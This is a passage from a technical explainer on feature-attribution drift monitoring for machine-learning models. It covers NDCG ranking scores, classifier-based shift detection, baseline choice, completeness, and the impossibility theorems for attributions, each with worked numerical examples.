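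Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the reference window, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the live window, and a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the reference window. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The live attributions affect the score only by determining how the features are ranked in the live window.

AWS illustrates the score with an invented model for college admissions:

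| Feature | Reference attribution | Live attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade point average (GPA) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed. DCG is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.715. For the original order, iDCG is 0.70 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 1.040. The ratio is 0.69, which is below 0.90, so the software raises an alert.

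Nigenda and colleagues chose NDCG because they wanted a fall in the ranking to count for more if the feature had a higher attribution in the training data. If two features both drop by two places, the one that used to matter more lowers the score more. But the weights fall off slowly, so some important changes of order barely affect the score. The formula gives these results for the six possible orders:

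| Live order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank | 1 | no |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | no |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | no |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | yes |
| Class rank, SAT, GPA | 0.71 | yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | yes |

Swapping the top two features gives a score of 0.93, so GPA could replace the SAT score as the most influential feature without triggering an alert. With two features, a swap triggers an alert only if the lower-ranked feature's reference attribution was less than about 62 per cent of the other's.

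The score also misses any change in size that leaves the order intact. If all three attributions fall by 90 per cent, to 0.07, 0.05 and 0.005, the score is 1. A serious fault could cause this. For example, a broken data pipeline might replace nine in ten records, chosen at random, with default values that are also the baseline. The attributions for those records would all be zero, so every mean absolute value would fall by about 90 per cent. The score would still be 1, even though the model would be receiving real data for only a tenth of its applicants.

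False alarms are also possible, because a small change in attributions can reverse the order of the features. Live attributions of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 for SAT, GPA and class rank give a score of 1. If SAT's attribution falls by 0.02 and class rank's rises by 0.02, the score drops to 0.69, the lowest possible for this model.

Mougan and colleagues make a similar criticism using a linear model of two features that both rise by the same amount. Their printed derivation mistakenly subtracts the new mean from the new data, which would leave the distribution of attributions unchanged, but the argument works if the reference mean stays fixed. With coefficients of 2 and 1 and normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 1 in both features increases each mean absolute attribution by 46 per cent. The feature with the larger coefficient still ranks first, so NDCG stays at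 1.

They also tested NDCG on US census data, adding a growing share of people from a group that was absent from the training data. The score often levelled off once the group made up 20 to 40 per cent of the data. It may still be low enough at that point to trigger an alert, but it no longer shows whether the problem is getting worse.

Amazon's median option does not suit the formula, because medians can be negative, and negative reference attributions can take NDCG outside the range of 0 to 1. For example, if two features have reference medians of 0.5 and −0.5 and then swap ranks, the formula gives −1.

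When the NDCG score falls below 0.90, the log records the class and the score but not which feature's attribution changed. An operator can find that in the summarised attribution of each feature, which the software publishes separately, as AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis* describes. Customers can also set their own alarms on metrics in CloudWatch, Amazon's general monitoring service. An alarm on the SAT score's attribution would detect the 90 per cent fall that NDCG misses.

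### Training a classifier to find the change

Mougan and colleagues compare all the features' attributions together. Their Explanation Shift Detector, which appeared in a journal in January 2025, turns the comparison into a classification problem:

1. Train the model and set aside a held-out sample from the same source as the training data.
2. Compute attributions for the held-out sample and label them 0, then do the same for the new data and label them 1.
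3. Train a second model, the detector, to predict these labels from the attributions alone.
4. Test the detector on attributions that it has not seen, and measure how well it separates the two groups.
5. If it separates them, examine which features' attributions it relies on.

The labels record only which sample an input came from, so the method does not need the true outcomes. It uses a held-out sample because a model can overfit its training examples, and its attributions for them may then differ from those for new inputs even if nothing has shifted.

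The AUC, the area under the detector's receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the detector separates new inputs from held-out ones. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen new input a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. Mougan and colleagues treat the AUC as the size of the shift.

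The AUC measures how distinguishable the two samples are, not how much the predictions have changed. If 10 per cent of the new inputs come from a completely different group that the detector always recognises, and the rest are normal, the AUC is 0.55. It is also about 0.55 if a single attribution follows a bell curve and rises by 0.18 standard deviations on every input. An operator would want to respond differently to these two cases but cannot tell them apart from the AUC alone.

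The changes a detector can find depend on the kind of model it uses. Mougan and colleagues mostly use logistic regression, which scores a weighted sum of the attributions. When every feature has the same mean attribution in both samples, the best weights are all zero and the detector finds nothing. It would miss the change in which income and debt began to have attributions of the same sign. A detector built from decision trees can learn that pattern.

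Logistic regression can detect a new correlation between two features that a model multiplies together. If the features average zero and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, as in Mougan and colleagues' product example, each feature's mean attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

### Setting the threshold

Google Cloud's monitor has a separate threshold for each feature. The default is 0.3, which the set-up guide defines as a distance between distributions of input values. The same number would make little sense as a universal limit on attributions, because they are in the units of the model's output. A change of 0.3 in mean absolute attribution would be very large for a model that outputs a probability, but negligible for one that predicts house prices in dollars. An operator therefore has to decide how large a change matters for each model. With hundreds of features, even a low false-alarm rate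 per feature can produce frequent alerts.

Amazon's alarm threshold of 0.90 has no units, but how much attributions must change to cross it depends on the model. When all the features have similar reference attributions, even completely reversing their ranking gives a score close to 1, so the alarm might never sound.

The detector produces one number for all the features, but its threshold must also be chosen carefully. According to the documentation of skshift, the Python package that implements the method, an AUC above 0.5 indicates change. But in a finite sample with no shift, the AUC would exceed 0.5 about half the time. The package's worked example reports an AUC of 0.74 on artificial data, but the test includes the same 1,000 normal inputs that the code passes to the detector for training.

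Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 and compared the AUC for each state's 2018 data with a better baseline, the AUC for held-out Californian data from 2014. An operator can similarly compute the AUC for past windows that had no known faults and set the alarm threshold above the usual values. Those windows should cover ordinary seasonal changes, which Google Cloud lists among the common causes of attribution drift.

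### Where the commercial tools stand

Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor and Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Clarify computes the attributions for the monitor. Amazon plans no new features for either service.

As a replacement, AWS recommends a set of open-source monitoring solutions that run on its cloud services and use Evidently AI, a library for drift reports, and MLflow, which logs the results. AWS says the set covers attribution drift, but none of the seven ready-made solutions it lists has that as its stated focus. To monitor it, AWS advises customers to run the open-source SHAP library on a schedule and add the results to their other metrics. Customers then have to decide for themselves how to summarize the attributions and what threshold to use.

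Google Cloud's Model Monitoring has an older version for production use and a newer one in preview. It can track attributions but relies on a separate service, Vertex Explainable AI, to compute them. Google deprecated that service on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Model Monitoring is not on Google's list of deprecated features, but customers who use it to track attributions will probably need to compute them another way after the shutdown. Google suggests open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME. Mougan and colleagues found that their detector worked about equally well with either. They used SHAP because it ran much faster on their tree-based model, and they warn that LIME's attributions can be unstable.

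## How does the choice of baseline change the alarm?

Open-source attribution libraries usually require the operator to supply a baseline or a background set as well as a model. The attributions divide the difference between the output being explained and a baseline output, so they explain a score only in comparison with that baseline. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* says to expect different explanations of the same prediction under different baselines, and calls the choice of baseline crucial.

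*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example from consumer lending. A model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a high-income applicant, too high a risk for approval. When the baseline was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the baseline was only accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, respectively.

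Both sets of numbers are correct, and the operator cannot tell from the data which comparison to make. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) concludes from tests of integrated gradients that nobody can know the right baseline for a task in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked.

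The baseline is chosen separately from the reference window. Both windows share the same baseline, but whether its effect cancels out when the monitor compares them depends on how the monitor summarises the attributions.

### One shift under three baselines

A simple example is the model f = x, which returns its only feature unchanged. The feature's values are 9 and 11 in the reference window and 11 and 13 in the live window. With both Shapley values and integrated gradients, each attribution is the feature's value minus the baseline.

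| Baseline | Reference attributions | Live attributions | Mean absolute value | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 11 | 11, 13 | 10 → 12 (up 20%) | 10 → 12 |
| 10 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 1 → 2 (up 100%) | 0 → 2 |
| 11 | −2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 → 1 (no change) | −1 → 1 |

If an alert fires when the mean absolute attribution rises by half, only the monitor with a baseline of 10 will detect this shift. With a baseline of 12, the mean absolute attribution would fall from 2 to 1. For this model, the mean absolute attribution is the average distance between the values and the baseline, which can rise, fall or stay the same when the values move from one side of the baseline to the other.

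The signed mean rises by 2 in every row. Changing the baseline adds the same constant to every attribution in both windows, so the constant cancels when the monitor subtracts one mean from the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5 in all three cases.

Amazon's ranking score, which sorts features by a summary such as the mean absolute attribution, depends on the baseline. Suppose the model adds a second feature, with a baseline of 0, whose values are 1.8 and −1.8 in both windows. With a baseline of 10 for the first feature, its mean absolute attribution rises from 1 to 2 and now exceeds the second feature's 1.8. The score drops to 0.88, which triggers an alert. With a baseline of 0 or 11, the features keep their order and the score is 1.

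Signed means do not solve the problem for models with interactions. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and every input is (2, 3) in the reference window and (4, 3) in the live window. With a baseline of (0, 0), both attributions rise from 3 to 6, although x₂ has not changed. With a baseline of (2, 3), the attribution of x₁ rises from 0 to 6 and that of x₂ stays at 0. By completeness, the attributions rise by 6 in total under any fixed baseline, but the baseline determines each feature's share. An engineer who used the zero baseline to look for the cause would suspect x₂ as well as x₁.

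### Fixed and refreshed references

An operator may refresh the background set from live data so that it reflects current conditions. In the first example, the background set would then contain 9 and 11 for the reference window and 11 and 13 for the live window. Each attribution is now the value minus the background mean, which is 10 in the reference window and 12 in the live window, so the attributions are −1 and 1 in both. Because the attributions are the same in both windows, no summary of them can reveal the shift, and neither can a detector trained on them to tell the windows apart.

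When a window serves as its own background set, a change in spread would still show up in the attributions. If the live values were 8 and 16, their attributions would be −4 and 4. Nonlinear models can also give different attributions when all the data shift by the same amount. But the signed mean of each feature's attributions is exactly zero for every model, so it is useless as a signal. The average covers every pair of inputs in the window in both directions, and the attributions for input A compared with input B are the opposite of those for B compared with A, so they cancel.

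Refreshing the background set moves the missing information into the expected value, which is the mean prediction on that set. In the example, the expected value rises from 10 to 12. An operator who refreshes the set therefore needs to watch the expected value as well. With many features, a change in the expected value would not show which feature was responsible.

*RelShap* (2026) uses the full data set as its reference rather than only the training data, and argues that this choice has a negligible effect as long as the two have the same distribution. It does not consider large shifts, which are the reason for running a monitor.

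A fixed baseline has the opposite problem, because it becomes outdated. Suppose inflation gradually raises the normal values from 9 and 11 to 19 and 21. If the operator keeps both the old reference window and the baseline of 10, the mean absolute attribution rises from 1 to 10, and the alarm sounds every day for a change everybody knows about. If the operator updates the reference window but keeps the baseline at 10, the alarm stops, but the monitor becomes less sensitive. A further rise of 2 would increase the mean absolute attribution from 10 to 12, or 20 per cent, whereas the same rise originally doubled it.

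A baseline far from the data can make attributions less reliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a straight line from a baseline outside the data starts in a region where the model had no training examples, so training did not constrain the slopes there. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, that integrated gradients gives unreliable values with distant baselines. A data shift can leave even a well-chosen baseline far from the new data. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* raises the broader concern that attribution methods can be sensitive to shifts and may therefore be unreliable on drifted data.

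A fixed baseline keeps slow changes visible but eventually goes out of date. Refreshing it solves that problem but hides any change the new baseline has absorbed. One compromise is to replace the baseline only on set occasions, such as when the model is retrained, and recompute the attributions for both windows against the new baseline. In the example, a new baseline of 12 for both windows would give signed means of −2 and 0, which preserves the rise of 2.

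### Blindness at the baseline

Under integrated gradients, a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. A medical model might correctly predict a high risk, but with a baseline of zero, blood sugar would get no attribution. With a black image as the baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get none either. Shapley values with a single baseline have the same problem, because replacing a value with an identical one never changes the output.

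The baseline is supposed to represent a feature's absence, so a feature at its baseline value should get no credit. This creates an unavoidable blind spot, and choosing another baseline only moves it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the mean as the baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion. All three variables showed little importance near the centre of the system's path.

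For a monitor, the blind spot matters most when a data feed fails. Software has to record something in place of a missing value, and common codes are zero, the feature's average and an impossible number such as −999. Suppose the feed behind the model f = x fails completely. The mean absolute attribution then depends on both the code and the baseline:

| Value recorded | Baseline 0 | Baseline 10 |
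|---|---|---|
| Normal data (9 and 11) | 10 | 1 |
| 0 for every input | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for every input | 10 | 0 |
| −999 for every input | 999 | 1,009 |

The same fault can look like a complete loss of importance, a tenfold rise or no change. When the software fills in the average and the baseline is zero, the average attribution stays at 10, although the model no longer receives any information about individual inputs. An alert that fires only when importance falls would miss the failure in four of the six combinations of fill-in value and baseline, because the attribution rises or stays the same.

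The drop in feature F1's attribution that alerted Google's engineer is consistent with a feed that recorded missing values at or near the baseline. If the feed had recorded them as a value further from the baseline, the same migration fault could have made F1 look more important. A count of missing values does not depend on the baseline, so it can help an operator interpret either result.

Categories coded as numbers cause a similar problem. If a feature uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four types of loan, then 0 means one of those types, not that the type is unknown. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that a zero baseline makes the attributions meaningless in such cases.

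A change in how a feature is recorded can cause a false alarm even if someone corrects the model for it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds a constant to a model's inputs while keeping its outputs the same, and finds that integrated-gradients attributions can still change, depending on the baseline. For example, a pipeline might switch a temperature from Celsius to kelvin, which adds about 273 to every value, while an engineer makes the model subtract 273. If the baseline stays at 0, it now means absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water. For the model f = x, the mean absolute attribution would jump from 10 to 283 with no change in any prediction. Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, but this prevents the jump only if the engineer converts the baseline too.

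### Zero, mean, blur, training data and mask tokens

The most common choices differ in the comparison they make and in how they can mislead a monitor:

| Baseline | Each input is compared with | Main risk for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | an input recorded as all zeros | zero may be a real or extreme value |
| Mean | the average input | no real input may look like the average |
| Blurred image | the same image without fine detail | the baseline changes along with the input |
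| Random training inputs | the training population | opposite contributions can cancel |
| Mask token | the same text with words hidden | the model may never have seen such a token |

A mask token is a placeholder that some language models learn to treat as a hidden word. Models trained only to predict the next word usually have no such token, so removing text from a prompt causes other problems.

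Researchers usually use ablation tests to compare baselines. They compute attributions with each baseline, overwrite the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A larger fall suggests that the attributions are highest for the features the model uses.

Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images that an image classifier had labelled correctly. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform random noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test overwrote pixels by blurring them. When the researchers instead overwrote a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

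Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline on five tabular data sets with four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. Averages over training data, constant values, blurring and Gaussian noise around the input generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant possible input often did no better than a random baseline, although uniform noise had done well on images. Haug and colleagues suggest that both can fall outside the range of realistic data. No baseline was best everywhere, and on credit-card fraud all of them did equally well.

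The good result for constant baselines does not show that zero is safe for raw data, because Haug and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero. A zero baseline would therefore have been the average value. On unscaled data, it could be far from typical, like an annual income or blood pressure of zero.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also found large differences between baselines. It scored integrated gradients on 500 images by how well the method identified the pixels that mattered. The score was 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred image, nearly double the lowest. The paper's own method replaces the straight path with one that adds coarse structure before fine detail, and its score varied only from 0.314 to 0.345 across baselines. This suggests that the path accounts for part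 of the sensitivity, although the evidence comes from the method's developers.

Ablation tests have a weakness too, because overwriting a feature requires a replacement value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that this can happen even for a linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, integrated gradients is among the best methods, but if it adds uniform noise, methods based on the slope alone are best. The success of blurred baselines in tests that blur pixels is therefore less convincing.

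The tests also measure how well attributions rank the features of a single input, not how well they reveal a change between two windows. Haug and colleagues distinguish static baselines, which are the same for every input, from dynamic ones, which depend on the input. A blurred copy of the input image is a dynamic baseline. If a camera fault brightens every pixel by the same amount, the blurred copy brightens equally, so the difference between the image and its baseline stays the same. A linear model's attributions would then not change, even if its predictions did. A baseline made by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the input has the same effect. A baseline that scores well on the tests can therefore hide a shift, as a refreshed background set does.

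Some newer proposals also choose the baseline separately for each input. Morasso and colleagues use a point on the model's decision boundary, where the model scores the classes equally, so that the sign of an attribution shows which class the feature pushes the prediction towards. They tested this only on synthetic data. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) builds the background set from data that closely resemble the anomaly being explained. A baseline chosen this way can make an individual explanation more relevant, but in a monitor it would change with the data.

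### Does averaging over many baselines remove the problem?

If no single baseline is right, one option is to average the attributions over many. Shapley methods with a background set already do this. Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal attribution equals the average of the attributions computed against each background input. Expected gradients does the same for integrated gradients, usually with baselines drawn from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on another variant of integrated gradients, says averaging makes attributions more stable in practice, and mentions work in particle physics where averaging gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

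Averaging over several baselines reduces blindness to features that match the baseline, because a black pixel that gets no credit against a black baseline will get some against brighter ones. But the operator still has to choose which inputs to average over, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging has "simply postponed the problem."

For a linear model, averaging attributions over several baselines gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines. In the example f = x, averaging over baselines of 9 and 11 gives the same attributions as a single baseline of 10. The mean absolute attribution still doubles after the shift, and an input of 10 still gets an attribution of zero.

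For other models, the average attribution can hide large contributions that cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But when they compared the prediction with one background input at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60 per cent of comparisons. Its attribution was strongly positive against some inputs and strongly negative against others, so a monitor that stored only the average would not record how much the hour mattered.

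The average attribution can also come almost entirely from a few background inputs. In a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly found an average attribution of −0.03 for capital gains. When they grouped the background inputs by the attributions they produced, a group containing 4.4 per cent of the inputs gave an attribution of −0.70, and the others gave almost zero. They also tried background inputs whose values were drawn at random from each feature's whole range. Nearly all of these had a capital gain, although over 90 per cent of the people in the data have none, and the average attribution became −0.79, by far the largest of any feature. Both −0.03 and −0.79 are averages over many background inputs, so the number of baselines cannot explain the difference.

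The mix of inputs in a background set matters for the same reason. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) describes these data as prior information about the population. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.30. If the background set contains mostly ordinary payments and has an average score of 0.05, the attributions add up to 0.25. If half of it consists of known frauds and the average is 0.50, they add up to −0.20, which means the features lowered the score instead of raising it.

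Averaging also takes more computation and adds sampling error. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background sets of each size and computed attributions for 13,476 patients. As the set size grew from 100 to 1,000, the variance of the attribution for age, summed over the patients, fell from 153 to 11. A score for agreement between the feature rankings, which is 1 when they match exactly, rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. The features in the middle of the ranking were the least stable, so swaps among them could trigger a monitor based on rank.

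Summarising the training data by a small number of cluster centres reduces this variation but also changes what is being estimated. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background distribution as part of what the method estimates. Using data on 45,000 borrowers, it compares attributions from 100 cluster centres and from random samples of 100 borrowers with those from the full training data. The clusters gave more consistent results from run to run than the random samples, but roughly three to eight times further from the full-data attributions. For a decision tree, the three leading features differed from the full-data result by more than the paper's reference level in 89 per cent of comparisons with clusters, against 6 per cent with random samples. A monitor can still use cluster centres if it keeps the same ones for both windows, but recomputing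 them from new data also changes the baseline for every attribution.

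## What is lost when contributions must add up?

Whatever the baseline, the attributions for an input must add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the baseline. This makes attributions convenient to monitor, but it also divides the joint effects of several features into a separate number for each. A monitor that tracks those numbers can raise an alarm over changes that cancel out, or miss a change in how features combine.

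### Two properties called additivity

Researchers use "additivity" for two properties. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use it for linearity, which concerns sums of models. *Feature Importance* (2023) uses it for completeness, which concerns the sum of one input's attributions.

Linearity is useful to an operator who runs more than one model. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.20 under a lender's old model and 0.12 under the retrained one, for the same applicant and background set. The difference of −0.08 is, by linearity, income's attribution for the new model minus the old one. The operator can separate the effect of the update from the effect of new data by running both versions on the same inputs.

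Completeness gives attributions common units and lets an operator sum them over groups of features. It also ensures that a change in the output always shows up in the attributions. Mougan and colleagues state this as a proposition: if a model gives different outputs for two inputs, at least one feature's attribution differs between them. This follows because the reference output plus the attributions equals the output, so identical attributions would mean identical outputs. The proposition holds only while the reference stays fixed, because refreshing the background set can shift the reference output by the same amount as the output and leave the attributions unchanged.

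The guarantee is weak for a whole window. If the average prediction of a model with 40 features rises by 0.1, the signed means of the attributions must rise by 0.1 in total, so at least one must rise by 0.0025 or more. If the rise is spread evenly, a threshold of 0.01 on each feature would not trigger an alert. The guarantee also doesn't cover summaries that discard signs or sizes, such as the mean absolute value and Amazon's ranking score.

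### Contributions that cancel

Attributions can change a great deal while predictions stay the same, because changes in different features' attributions can cancel out. Taly and Sato acknowledge that this can cause false positives. In Mougan and colleagues' example, two features swapped their ranges of 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, but the model f = x₁ + x₂ was still right, so an alert would have been a false alarm.

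With a different model, the same exchange would justify an alert. A decision tree can't extrapolate, so it treats any value beyond its training range like the nearest value it has seen. A deep tree trained on the original ranges would therefore treat every live value of either feature as about 1, and predict about 2 for every input:

| After the exchange | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
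| Average prediction | 2, as before | about 2, as before |
| Change in average attribution of x₁ | +1 | about +0.5 |
| Change in average attribution of x₂ | −1 | about −0.5 |
| Average size of error | 0 | about 0.33 |

The attributions move in the same directions for both models, and they change less for the tree, even though it is now often wrong. An operator can't tell from the attributions alone whether the model still works. Checking the raw inputs would help, because it would show that every live value of x₁ lies outside the training range.

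Attributions that cancel can also give early warning of a change in predictions. Suppose rising incomes add 0.02 a month to a lender's average score, while shorter credit histories subtract 0.02. The average score stays flat until most new applicants have no credit history. Histories then can't get much shorter, so rising incomes start to push the average score up. Monitoring attributions would have shown both trends months earlier.

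Other features offset each other permanently. For example, the share of income from wages usually falls when the share from self-employment rises. If a model gives both shares the same weight, their attributions cancel. Summing the two attributions, as with a loan's grade and sub-grade, removes the false alarm, but the operator has to know in advance which features offset each other and why.

### Interactions that disappear

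Completeness also requires a method to divide an interaction's effect among the features involved, and the resulting attributions no longer show that there was an interaction. Take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), where each feature is either +1 or −1. Both Shapley values and integrated gradients split the product equally, so each attribution is +1/2 when the signs match and −1/2 when they differ.

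If the two features become identical, their product is always 1 and every attribution is +1/2:

| | Independent features | Identical features |
|---|---|---|
| Values of each feature | half +1, half −1 | half +1, half −1 |
| Predictions | half +1, half −1 | all +1 |
| Signed mean attribution | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of the features | tied | tied |

The mean absolute value that Google chose in 2021 doesn't change, and Amazon's ranking score stays at 1. The signed mean and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance do change, because the distribution of the attributions changes.

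A check on predictions would also catch this change, but it can miss changes in two interactions that offset each other. Suppose f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, again with a baseline of zero. In the reference window, x₁ and x₂ always match while x₃ and x₄ always have opposite signs, and in the live window this is reversed. Every prediction is 0 in both windows, each feature is still +1 half the time, and every mean absolute attribution is still 1/2. An operator who combined Google's summary with checks on predictions and on each feature's values would see no change. The signed mean attributions would show it, because each one moves by 1.

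Even the signed attributions can stay the same when the model reaches its output in a very different way. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 3 at (1, 1) and also at (−3, −3). Both methods give each feature 1.5 at either point. At (1, 1), each feature contributes 1 on its own and 0.5 as its half of the product term. At (−3, −3), these amounts are −3 and 4.5. If every input moved from the first point to the second, no summary of the attributions would change.

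Dividing a product equally also makes it harder to find the source of a fault. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of d independent features, each with a mean of zero. Each feature's Shapley value is the output divided by d, regardless of that feature's own value. At (10, 0.1, 1), for example, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. If a data pipeline switched the first feature from feet to inches, all three attributions would become twelve times larger, so a monitor would raise an alarm but flag all three features equally.

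Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the linearity axiom. Shapley's theorem needs this axiom to single out one method, but they see little meaning in the sum of two games, and they cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They also show that, without it, a method could divide the output equally among all the features that have any effect. This would be useless for a linear model, because a large coefficient would get the same credit as a small one. Linearity rules this out for linear models, but Shapley values still give this equal division for products of centred features. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as equal division is for linear ones, if the user wants to know which changes in the data would most change the prediction.

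### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far use models chosen to cause trouble. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, shows that such models exist for every attribution method that has the two properties. The argument has four premises:

1. The class of possible models is moderately rich. It contains functions made of several straight pieces, which can rise in one place and fall in another. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not.
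2. The attribution method is complete.
3. The method is linear in a limited sense. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. This asks for less than linearity across all models, so the theorems cover more methods.
4. The user sees the attributions for one input and has to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly.

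The attributions can be no better than random guessing for this decision. The user's rule has one probability of being right when the first claim is true and another when the second is true. In the worst case, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a coin flip.

When attributions must add up to the change in output, they can fail to show whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Suppose a model with one feature computes f = x(2 − x), with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0, even though the slope at 2 is −2. The attribution for g = x(x − 2) is also 0, for the same reason, but its slope at 2 is +2. If a user who sees an attribution of 0 answers "rising" with probability p, the answer is right for g with probability p and for f with probability 1 − p. The user's average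 accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, whatever the value of p.

The proof extends this idea. A flexible model can behave either way near the input and then change elsewhere to produce the same attribution. When there are several features, the third premise lets us apply the argument to one feature at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, identifying features it should not rely on, and recourse, which means advising people how to change their features to get a better outcome.

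Kumar and colleagues had already given an example of failed recourse, using the same parabola raised by 1. They drew background values from a standard normal distribution, for which the model's average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the model's maximum output.

A monitor usually compares many attributions from one fixed model and looks for a change, which is not the task in the fourth premise. The theorems don't rule out success at this, but they do affect how an operator should interpret an alert. Suppose all the inputs to f = x(2 − x) move from 1 to 2. The attribution falls from 1 to 0, which looks like a feature that has stopped mattering, as F1 did at Google. But the slope has gone from 0 to −2, so small errors in the feature now affect the output much more than before.

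The same mistake could lead an operator to stop watching the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes a common practice of discarding features with small mean absolute attributions. If half the inputs to f = x(2 − x) were 0 and half were 2, the feature's mean absolute attribution would be zero, and a monitor that tracked only the top features would omit it.

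### Simpler models, direct tests and incomplete attributions

The theorems show that attributions can fail for some model in a rich class, so one way to respond is to restrict the class. For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. For a smooth model with one feature, it gives the average slope between the baseline and the input. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of x, the slope at the input differs from that average by at most M/2 times the distance. In the example, the slope of f changes by 2 per unit and the distance is 2, so an attribution of 0 implies only that the slope at the input is between −2 and 2. If the slope changed by at most 0.1 per unit, that range would narrow to between −0.1 and 0.1.

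Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this reply into a general theory. They start with all the models that would give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a set of functions can fit random noise. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. They suggest that a developer could disclose that a model is simple, or provide explanations that hold throughout a region around the input instead of at a single point.

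An operator who controls the model can follow the first suggestion by limiting its depth, but a simple model may not be enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups. For x₁x₂, treating the pair as a single feature gives it the whole product, so there is nothing to divide. The operator still needs to know which features to group.

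Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether f = x(2 − x) falls just above 2, an operator can run it at 2 and 2.1, which gives 0 and −0.21. A monitor could do the same for a sample of inputs in each window. In the example where the inputs move from 1 to 2, an increase of 0.1 changes the output by −0.01 in the reference window and −0.21 in the live window, which clearly shows the growing sensitivity. With 40 features, this takes 41 runs per input, compared with the 1,000 that KernelSHAP might use.

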